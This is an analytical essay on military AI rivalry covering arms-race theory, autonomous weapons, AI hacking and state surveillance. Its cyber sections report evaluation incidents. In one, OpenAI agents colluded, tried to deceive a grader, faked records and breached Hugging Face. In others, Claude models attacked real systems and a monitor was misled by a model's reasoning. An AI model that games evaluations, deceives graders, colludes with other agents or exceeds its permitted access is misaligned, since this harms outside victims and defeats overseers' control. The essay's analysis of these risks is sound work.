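Scharre (2021) argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that states were not in an arms race, though their hurry might suggest one. His definition requires rivals' defence spending to grow by more than 10 per cent a year, instead of the usual 4 or 5. The United States spent about $5 billion on AI research and development for defence in fiscal year 2020, around 0.7 per cent of its defence budget. That figure is old and leaves out most private investment, but Scharre's warning about safety does not depend on it.

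He thinks the fear of falling behind could make armed forces cut corners on testing, even if spending stays modest. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem. The same problem later caused a crash that killed 19 American service members. Slow bureaucracy does not prevent this. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from first idea to first operational deployment, yet went into production before its first test flight.

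Neither aircraft was an AI weapon, and Scharre offers them as analogies. He adds that commanders' desire for weapons they can trust pushes in the other direction. But AI makes testing harder. The 2025 paper by Simmons-Edler and colleagues gives the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. An army may discover such a weakness only when it fights somewhere new.

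Scharre advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", because this could encourage others to take shortcuts. Beall's call to "dominate" the military competition goes against that advice. A plan to redirect AI rivalry into narrow military systems could reduce the risk of shortcuts by setting common standards for testing.

### Do such weapons make war easier to start?

In a 2024 paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make wars more frequent even if the weapons worked well. A government that can send machines instead of soldiers expects fewer deaths on its own side and less opposition at home. It might then attack a weaker country more readily, or risk a small clash with an equal that could grow into a larger war. The weaker side, unable to kill many enemy soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination.

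This argument rests on the favourable assumption that autonomous weapons do not increase civilian casualties. Better engineering cannot remove the problem, because more capable weapons reduce the attacker's losses further. If these weapons cut the deaths in each war by 40 per cent, total deaths would still rise if the number of wars grew by more than two-thirds.

Nobody knows whether it would grow that much, and recent wars give the argument mixed support. In Ukraine, drones have supplemented mass armies without replacing them, and both sides have suffered enormous losses. The war against Iran began with attacks from the air, which put relatively few American lives at risk, but the war has become a political burden. President Trump and Vice President Vance have acknowledged that it probably contributed to their party's election defeats in November, O'Connor reports. This suggests that leaders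 may underestimate the consequences of a war when they start it. Steven Feldstein, a former American official quoted by O'Connor, thinks that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

### Can automation spare lives?

Supporters of automated weapons can point to Patriot's record in 2003. The Defense Science Board found that the batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage or deaths. In 1991, a single Iraqi missile killed 28 American soldiers at a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after a Patriot battery failed to track it. The nine interceptions in 2003 could therefore easily have saved more lives than the three lost to Patriot fire. Hawley himself accepts that people could not cope with a large missile attack without a high level of automation.

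People make similar mistakes with less automation. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026. All the crews survived. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automation in air defence, examines this case alongside the Patriot accidents.

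The case for automation is weaker for offensive weapons than for defensive ones. An interceptor has to hit an incoming missile, and its crew can see whether it has. A cruise missile can land exactly where its crew aimed it and still kill children if the database entry for the target is wrong. Faster targeting also increases the number of strikes. If an army mistakenly hits civilians in one strike in 500, 1,000 strikes would produce two such errors. Software that halved the error rate but allowed 10,000 strikes would produce ten. Automation saves civilians only if it reduces the error rate by a larger factor than it increases strikes, or if the additional strikes shorten the war. In Iran, the additional strikes had not shortened the war by late November, the ninth month of fighting.

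### How far the damage spread

Each of these accidents killed between one person and a few hundred, and none started a wider war. That is far less harm than people fear from superintelligence, and it supports the view that many failures of narrow military AI are survivable. But circumstances helped contain the accidents. The Patriot batteries hit aircraft on their own side, so nobody fired back, and one command could restrict every battery. The strike on Minab came when the United States and Iran were already at war. A similar error that killed a rival's pilots during a tense peace could provoke retaliation.

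The record contains no war between major powers in which both sides relied on autonomous weapons, which is where flash escalation would be most likely. In Ukraine, only one side is a nuclear power, and people still appear to choose most of the targets. Even ten wars between major powers using autonomous weapons without runaway escalation would leave a lot of doubt about the risk, because if each had a 26 per cent chance of escalating, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none would.

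## Cyber incidents and whether offensive AI can stay narrow

AI for hacking is harder to keep narrow than software that steers a drone into a tank, which may be unable to do anything else. To break into a foreign network, an attacker has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a program that exploits the mistake, and change plans when a defender responds. Good programmers have the same abilities, and AI companies train their general models to have them too. This makes cyber offence the hardest test of whether military AI can be kept separate from general AI.

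### Where the best AI hackers come from

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic (2026) gave it to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software first. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's researchers worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks and combine these into a complete intrusion.

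*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and acting on its own, and that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. The blogger harshitrathod (2026) quotes Anthropic's security team, which called the skill "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Anthropic has since sold models of this class in two forms. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that they are the same model, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in cybersecurity and biology.

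Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests into a single index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI could not tell whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws, because Glasswing brought a surge of spending, and earlier models might have found the same ones for the same money. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a clear improvement, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

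A general model's mathematical ability can also be used for offence. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). An intelligence agency would value such a discovery highly, so even governments that only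 care about codebreaking have a reason to want the most capable general models. Since two companies found such weaknesses separately, a third developer might find some too.

This evidence shows that the best-known hacking systems came from general models, but it does not rule out a narrow one. Companies have little commercial reason to build a model that can only hack, and intelligence agencies do not publish their tools. However, a state that wanted the strongest available cyber weapon in 2026 would have started with a general model.

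### The agents that entered Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of test problems called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each working on one problem, and meant to isolate them from each other and the internet.

Researchers from Redwood Research and the evaluation group METR spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical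 Report*. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The trouble began with problems that had no solution. ExploitGym's authors estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken in the intended way. The agents had worked out how to produce the right answers anyway, but they believed that a grader would read their records and reject any answer they had obtained by cheating. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the grader. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour:

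| Motive, with overlaps | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the grader | 97 |
| Finding solutions or earlier attempts | 89 |
| Gaining shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes agents looking up solutions more. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better test result. The attack could not have improved their result, because OpenAI's grader did not make the check they expected.

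The agents divided up the work, and one sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some put their own tests at risk to gather information for the group. Many recognised that the attack lay outside their task and joined anyway, although a few refused. METR found faked entries in about 7 per cent of the agents' records, and these entries all appeared to be small trials of a way to fool the grader.

The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and by 19 July had full control of a research cluster. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed". One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it might be the last such warning.

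METR's findings on motives are less certain than its counts of messages. Its staff could not read more than a thousand very long records in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July reported three incidents. It later found a fourth in records that the first search had missed. In each case the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left it connected. Anthropic's alignment assessment of September 2026 describes them:

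| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Accepted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
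| Internal research model | Broke into accounts of unrelated organisations | Misread the signs at first, then stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this in depth |

In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. It changed its view after re-running parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the target was real. The model mentioned possible harm more readily but usually kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. It considers the incidents serious but narrow, because each model worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide its actions.

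In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30 per cent of the time. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems would have missed the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real system was at risk.

Not every such case resulted from a faulty connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test run by the British institute, which had deliberately given the model access.

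### Would a military programme go the same way?

The companies partly and temporarily lost control of their agents while testing offensive hacking, which most redirection plans would still allow armed forces to pursue. The agents pursued aims that their operators had not predicted, and OpenAI's agents went unrestrained for more than a week. The people in charge could still override the agents, and OpenAI began shutting down its test after an alarm drew attention to it on 19 July.

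Armed forces might avoid some of the causes. OpenAI had left out safeguards it uses in its products. When it restored the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos regards the OpenAI case as mainly a failure of containment, and argues in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that ordinary security practice still decides the outcome.

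But a military hacking unit could not copy all of these precautions. It would have to remove any safeguard that stops a model from attacking computers, and it could not cut the model off from the outside world, because its targets are there. Some of those targets would also be impossible to break into, which is what led OpenAI's agents to look elsewhere. A unit could still limit the model to listed targets and stop it when it strays, but Opus 4.7 attacked the wrong company because it had a similar name.

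The failures were rare, with Anthropic's first three incidents involving six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a cyber command carrying out 100,000 runs a year would have about four such failures. Nobody knows whether the rate would carry over, since most of Anthropic's runs did not put the model in a similar situation and a real campaign might do so more often. The harm in 2026 was also small, and nobody died. A model that failed in the same way during a crisis might enter a hospital's network or a nuclear-armed state's command system.

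### NotPetya

A cyber weapon can spread beyond its target without being intelligent. On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. The program copied itself from machine to machine and made their data unusable. Within hours it had spread from the Ukrainian offices of international companies to their branches around the world. It crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx, and also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

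The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Maersk alone had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. Analysts disagree about whether the attackers wanted the program to spread abroad or did not care, but the attackers could not stop it after releasing it.

NotPetya followed fixed instructions and could not adapt when a defence blocked it. In an interview with Rodriguez, Paul Scharre discusses Conficker, an earlier program that spread across the internet. People wrote each new version by hand, which gave defenders time to respond. Scharre asks what would happen if such a program could study a network and rewrite itself. He expects AI to be adopted fastest and most dangerously in cyberwarfare, because software can attack at machine speed, while drones and tanks need fuel, transport and time to move.

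An adaptable program might also be easier to confine, because a model that understands its surroundings could check whether a computer belongs to the intended victim. NotPetya did this poorly. But the model would have to reach the right conclusion and treat it as important, and Mythos 5 did neither.

### When nobody knows who attacked

The US and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Investigators usually need time to trace an intrusion, because attackers work through other people's computers and may imitate each other. In a crisis, leaders may have to respond before investigators finish. They might blame the wrong state, or a third party might deliberately provoke two rivals.

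Victims also struggle to judge an intruder's purpose. Ben Buchanan argues in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) that states break into foreign networks partly to defend themselves, by learning what their rivals are planning, but that victims cannot easily tell this from preparation for an attack. Spying on a missile-warning network could look like the first stage of a nuclear strike. Rendall and colleagues point out the reverse danger, that a state enters a confrontation overestimating its own strength because it does not know an enemy has already compromised its systems.

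With autonomous agents, the attacker may not know who is responsible either. Willison recounts that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July but could not identify the model behind it. OpenAI had run the agents, but it made the connection only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began in earnest. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI realised what had happened when it contacted Hugging Face about passwords found in its own investigation. If two governments had been in the same position, the accused one would have denied the attack in good faith for days. A crisis hotline, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for drone incidents, helps only if the person answering knows what their own side's systems have done.

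Leaders who are unsure who attacked them may also hesitate to bomb a country that might be innocent. Governments responded to NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges, even though the attack did more economic damage than many air raids. That record is reassuring about attacks on companies in peacetime, but it is weaker evidence about an attack on military command systems when both sides already expect war.

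### How cyber tools spread

NotPetya spread partly through EternalBlue, a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret and an unknown group had published in April 2017. North Korean hackers had used it the month before NotPetya in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. A stolen program, unlike a stolen missile, can be copied without limit, and two US adversaries had used this one within three months of its publication.

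Leaks make attribution harder as well. Suppose investigators think there is an even chance that a rival state carried out an attack, and then find a tool that appears in 90 per cent of the rival's attacks and 5 per cent of everybody else's. The chance that the rival is guilty rises to about 95 per cent. If the tool has leaked and appears in half of everybody else's attacks, finding it raises the chance to only about 64 per cent.

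AI models can spread when thieves copy their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, or when other developers catch up and publish their own. The second is already happening. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best models in cyber ability. That is roughly where the leaders were in March or April, around the time Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The estimate is based on test scores rather than successful attacks, but it suggests that a leading state would keep a given advantage for months rather than years. According to Axios, OpenAI expects that attackers will soon deliberately assemble groups of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident.

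Drones spread too, but a group that wants a thousand of them must buy or build each one, while a group with an open model can run it on rented computers.

### Can defenders keep up?

The same models also help defenders find flaws to repair. By June 2026 the first 50 or so partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed and found 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks.

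These figures count discovered flaws, but finding a flaw protects no one until someone writes a patch and users install it. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw behind EternalBlue more than three months before NotPetya struck. Delays in installing patches would be far more dangerous if attackers could turn a published flaw into a working attack within hours, and Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in building attacks.

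Defenders may gain more than attackers when software is well maintained. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners on its code before Mythos Preview examined it and found one minor flaw. If most important software reached that standard, attackers would have far fewer flaws to exploit. Reaching it requires money and access to good models, and a hospital that runs old equipment may never do so. Willison argues that unequal access to models is hurting defenders.

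Permitting the proposed race would also weaken the defenders' case, because a government that finds a flaw can repair it or keep it as a weapon. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the National Security Agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years before the tool leaked. If states compete in cyber offence, they have more reason to hide the flaws their models find.

### What a limit on computation would leave

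A limit on training computation could separate drone vision programs from the AI models best at hacking quite well. Suppose a vision program performs 10¹¹ calculations for each image, and training takes three times as many. Showing it a million images a hundred times each would need 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of the amount that MIRI's draft would allow without a report. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, a 2023 model far weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴. Anthropic has not published a figure for Mythos Preview, but Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that its leap came largely from a renewed ability to make models bigger. The draft's ceiling would stop developers from training anything like it with present methods.

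The ceiling would not remove models that already exist. States and criminals could keep copies of open models, and MIRI's draft would let them train these further within limits. Fine-tuning experiments give reason to doubt that the effects of this training would stay confined to hacking. They could also get more from an old model by running it longer or running more copies. OpenAI found that agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning drove the Hugging Face attack, and METR concluded that the group reached some goals that even a long-running single agent probably could not have reached. A treaty would therefore have to control the computers that run models as well as those that train them. MIRI's draft partly does this by putting larger clusters under monitoring, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were running. Better algorithms would also gradually make the ceiling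 less effective.

A cyber race would continue under such a ceiling, with human hackers, self-copying programs like NotPetya, existing models and small specialised ones. The ceiling would probably limit finding flaws less than exploiting them. Epoch AI cites the security company AISLE, which says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Defenders would be better off than in the present race, because they can repair a flaw once they know about it. But another NotPetya would still be possible, and defenders would lose future models that might have made their software much safer.

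Governments would give up more in cyber offence than in drones, so they would have a stronger reason to ask for an exemption there. Exempting military hacking would reopen the general race, because the permitted systems could also write software, do mathematics and help design their successors. This problem is greatest for the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues, because states preparing to sabotage a rival's AI project would want the best general agents they could get.

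## Studies of AI surveillance and state power

Surveillance AI can do great harm while working exactly as its owners intend, so counting deaths or software failures misses most of the damage. A better measure, when a state watches its own population, is how far the technology helps the government stop protest and stay in power. When a state watches a rival's forces, the main question is whether the technology makes a nuclear first strike more tempting. Redirecting AI rivalry into narrow military systems would leave states free to compete in both kinds of surveillance.

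### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best-known measurements come from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They matched these by place and date with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 contracts that police and other security bodies gave to facial-recognition companies. Local police bought more facial-recognition technology in the three months after unrest.

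If police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology caused protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They used a program to select, from 18 weather measures and their combinations, those that best predicted local unrest on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. They then checked whether weather that favored protest produced less unrest in places that already had more police AI.

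Without its controls and one very small term, their result is *U* = 0.92*W* − 0.23*WA*, where *U* is unrest, *W* is how favourable the weather is to protest, and *A* is the local stock of police facial recognition. Each is measured in standard deviations, which show how much it typically varies. When *A* is zero, its average, one extra unit of favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92. When *A* is 1, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect of the weather by at least half, but cameras alone made no difference.

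The estimate of a quarter is uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a cut of about half, and it narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so cities with more police AI could differ in some other way that explains the result. Beraja and colleagues found no clear effect from AI bought by hospitals, schools and other non-police bodies, which makes general wealth or enthusiasm for technology a less likely explanation. Their method also measures only unrest that depends on the weather, so it may miss protests by people whose grievances are serious enough to bring them out in the rain.

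### What later studies add

Later research supports the main finding. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city. In the most heavily watched places, they reduced protests within 200 metres, though some protests may have moved a few streets away. The effects probably differ because a camera discourages only the people near it, while police can use facial recognition to identify organisers.

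Someone still has to visit those organisers. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, found that complaints were less likely to grow into unrest where the Chinese authorities employed more people to patrol and visit residents, while extra cameras had no such effect. In many neighbourhoods these workers are scored out of ten each month and lose two to five points if they fail to settle complaints and prevent collective action. Even in Shenzhen, a centre of China's technology industry, this work needs many people, according to CASSIS's *Exploring Shenzhen’s state gig economy* (2026).

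Local governments now use digital tools to supervise their neighbourhood workers too. Han Zhang, a sociologist at Brown University, examined 51,611 government contracts and found that protests fell in cities that did this. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) explains that the workers carry phones that track their movements and must upload live photographs to prove they are on patrol. This technology reduces the trouble rulers have always had with officials who avoid risky or tedious work.

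Yet protest in China has not disappeared. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 acts of dissent in 2025, 44 per cent more than in 2024. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the persistence of protest as a reason to doubt that AI gives autocrats full control. But surveillance could still be preventing some protests even as the total rises. For example, if economic hardship would have doubled the number of protests in a year and new technology stopped a quarter of them, observers would still count 50 per cent more than the year before.

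The counts are also incomplete. Freedom House (2026) checked 2,970 posts about protest on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that two-thirds had disappeared. The number has not kept rising, either. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) recorded 846 protests from April to June 2026, compared with 1,363 acts of dissent in the last quarter of 2025. Part of the drop may be seasonal, because protests over unpaid wages increase before the Lunar New Year.

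### How repression pays for exports

Police spending also helped the companies. In the two years after winning its first police contract from a place with recent unrest, a company produced about ten more software products than expected, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many of these were for shops and other private customers. The company also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and AI innovation can strengthen each other, though they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The extra products were mostly small advances in one field, so the study does not show that police money speeds up work on general agents.

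A companion study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), counted 1,636 international sales of surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, including 250 by China and 215 by the United States. Among the 100 largest economies, the average autocracy or weak democracy bought 2.2 systems from China and 0.8 from the United States, while the average strong democracy bought 1.6 from China and 2.4 from the United States. Autocracies and weak democracies bought more from China in years of unrest, and their elections tended to become less fair around the same time. The study does not show that the technology caused this decline, since a government that wants to rig an election may buy the technology as part of the same effort.

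It is uncertain how much buyers gain from Chinese surveillance technology. The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) predicts real improvements in buyers' surveillance but argues that Chinese equipment alone cannot reproduce the Communist Party's organisation. Carrozza and colleagues think the technology may matter most in partly democratic countries, because governments there can now buy what China took decades to build.

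### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

Hendrycks and colleagues warn in a single sentence that AI surveillance "might enable an unshakable totalitarian regime". The fuller argument starts from how dictatorships usually end: people revolt, soldiers and officials stop obeying, a leader dies and the successors change course, or a foreign power intervenes. AI could make each of these less likely:

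- The police could identify organisers before a crowd forms.
- Surveillance makes it harder for protesters to win over the regime's own supporters, as the United States Institute of Peace warns in *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action* (USIP, 2021).
- Armed drones could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on their neighbours.
- An AI system could go on enforcing a dead leader's rules.
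- If most powerful states had such systems, there might be no free country left to intervene or to serve as an example.

But permanence requires a very low risk of collapse. Suppose a regime has the same chance of falling every year:

| Chance of falling each year | Average time in power | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 13% |
| 1.5% | 67 years | 22% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 82% |

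Cutting the yearly risk by a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 per cent, would add 17 years on average. Even if the risk fell by nine-tenths, a dictatorship would last very long but not forever. The Chinese studies measure protests, not the survival of governments, so they cannot show which row is realistic.

Sceptics can reply that regimes have fallen despite heavy surveillance. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 citizens. It knew a great deal about the opposition, but on 9 October about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig and the security forces did not attack them. Moscow would no longer send troops to save the government, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The governments of Bangladesh and Syria, which also spied extensively on their citizens, both fell in 2024.

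These cases show that information is not enough if nobody is willing to act on it. They are weaker evidence about a government that can also automate the response, and none of the three had a surveillance system like China's. Even in China, people protested nationwide against Covid restrictions in 2022. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, but the Communist Party stayed in power.

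Public opinion might also limit surveillance, though the evidence is mixed. Carrozza and colleagues suggest that constant monitoring may erode the trust that autocracies partly depend on. But Guo found strong support for surveillance in China. A message about how cameras help care for children and the elderly raised that support by almost one point on a seven-point scale. The survey included too few people from Xinjiang and other minority regions, where surveillance is harshest.

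Losing control to a superintelligence would probably be harder to reverse than a dictatorship, because a superintelligence could copy itself, would not age, and might leave nobody alive to resist it, while a dictator grows old, depends on other people and can change policy. The difference shrinks if rulers hand over policing, armed force and the choice of a successor to machines, because the rulers may then be unable to take back control. A 500-year dictatorship would also harm many generations, even though Scher and colleagues would count it as a catastrophe that humanity survives.

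A ban on general agents would only partly reduce this danger. Chinese police were buying facial recognition years before today's language models existed, and they could keep using it under a ban. Reading a whole population's messages and judging what people mean is a more general task, but *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that ordinary language models can now classify texts, map social networks and write code, all of which state surveillance systems already use. A government could keep using existing models for this work if only new ones were banned.

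### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

AI might be able to track the submarines and truck-mounted missiles in a rival's second-strike force by combining sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals. A state that feared losing them to a surprise attack might launch early in a crisis, or let junior commanders decide when to fire. The state with the better sensors would also have a reason to hurry, since its advantage might last only until its rival found new ways to hide its forces.

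The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that such tracking would not make a disarming attack reliable. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If the target has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a single surviving missile could destroy a city.

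The defender can also make the task harder. If it adds 400 convincing decoys to 100 real targets, the attacker has to hit 500. The defender could also keep bombers in the air, or move submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy ships cannot follow. AI would help with deception as well as detection. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a "fog of war machine" that would use AI to hide what a state can do.

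Fearon means his argument to hold even for superintelligence. If it does, a narrow program for analysing sonar data is even less likely to make a disarming strike possible, which supports redirection. But his argument applies to states with large, well-protected forces. Britain's nuclear deterrent relies entirely on submarines, usually with only one on patrol, so an enemy that could follow that submarine half the time would threaten the whole deterrent during that time.

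Fearon acknowledges that the countermeasures are also dangerous. They might include nuclear weapons hidden on the seabed or smuggled into a rival's cities, and missiles that accept no new instructions after launch. Fearon also accepts that fear of a first strike could make war more likely in an intense crisis, and Rendall and colleagues add that this could happen even if the fear is unjustified. Fearon therefore makes a strong case that a confident government is unlikely to plan an attack, but a weaker case that a frightened government is unlikely to launch one in haste.

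### Monitoring that helps arms control

Better surveillance can also make treaties easier to reach, because a state is more willing to limit its weapons if it can check that its rival has done the same. Under SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missile silos by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's means of checking. In 2021, researchers in California used commercial satellite images to find about 120 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. AI could search many more images and detect changes sooner. Rendall and colleagues expect that highly capable general AI could help monitor arms agreements, but much of this image analysis needs only a narrow system.

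Inspectors can still use a month-old count of mobile missiles, but an attacker needs to know where each one is now. A missile truck that can travel at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of about 140 square kilometres after ten minutes, and about 5,000 after an hour. States could therefore exchange old images, or count submarines in harbour, without revealing where the weapons are during a crisis. But a state that builds a network for constant tracking cannot easily prove that it will use the data only for counting.

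Surveillance from outside would help less with an AI treaty. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage doubts that visible signs alone could distinguish civilian from military computing, or permitted from forbidden work. Inspectors would need access to the computers themselves, which would also give them access to military and commercial secrets.

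### Which kinds of surveillance could be safer outlets?

The most plausible safer outlet for AI rivalry is competition to count weapons, watch borders and detect preparations for war. Both sides can gain from it, because each has less reason to build weapons based on its worst guess about the other. The competition would be safer still if the two governments agreed to share some of the results.

Competition to track submarines and mobile missiles is a bad outlet for AI rivalry. Even if Fearon is right that the tracking would fail, each side's fear that the other might succeed would push both towards faster launches and riskier ways of hiding weapons. Governments could revive a Cold War idea and agree to leave each other's missile submarines alone in certain waters, but such a promise would be hard to verify.

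Domestic surveillance is barely an outlet for rivalry. Cameras in Chengdu do not make the United States less secure, so adding more would not give Beijing what it hopes to gain from superintelligence. Governments want these tools for reasons other than rivalry, and democracies want them too, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over domestic surveillance shows. Exporting the tools does involve rivalry, since China and the United States compete for customers and influence, but much of the harm would fall on people in the buying countries, who would have no say in the bargain.

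## Experiments on whether narrow training gives narrow behaviour

Plans that leave drones, hacking tools and surveillance open to competition assume that a system trained for one military job will do only that job. Whether that is true depends largely on how developers made the system.

### Two ways to make a system for one job

Developers can build a model for a single task from the start. To make a drone's image recogniser, they show a neural network many labelled pictures of tanks, lorries and buildings, and adjust it until it labels them correctly. Many developers save effort by starting with a network that already recognises everyday objects, but the finished model can still only output labels and positions.

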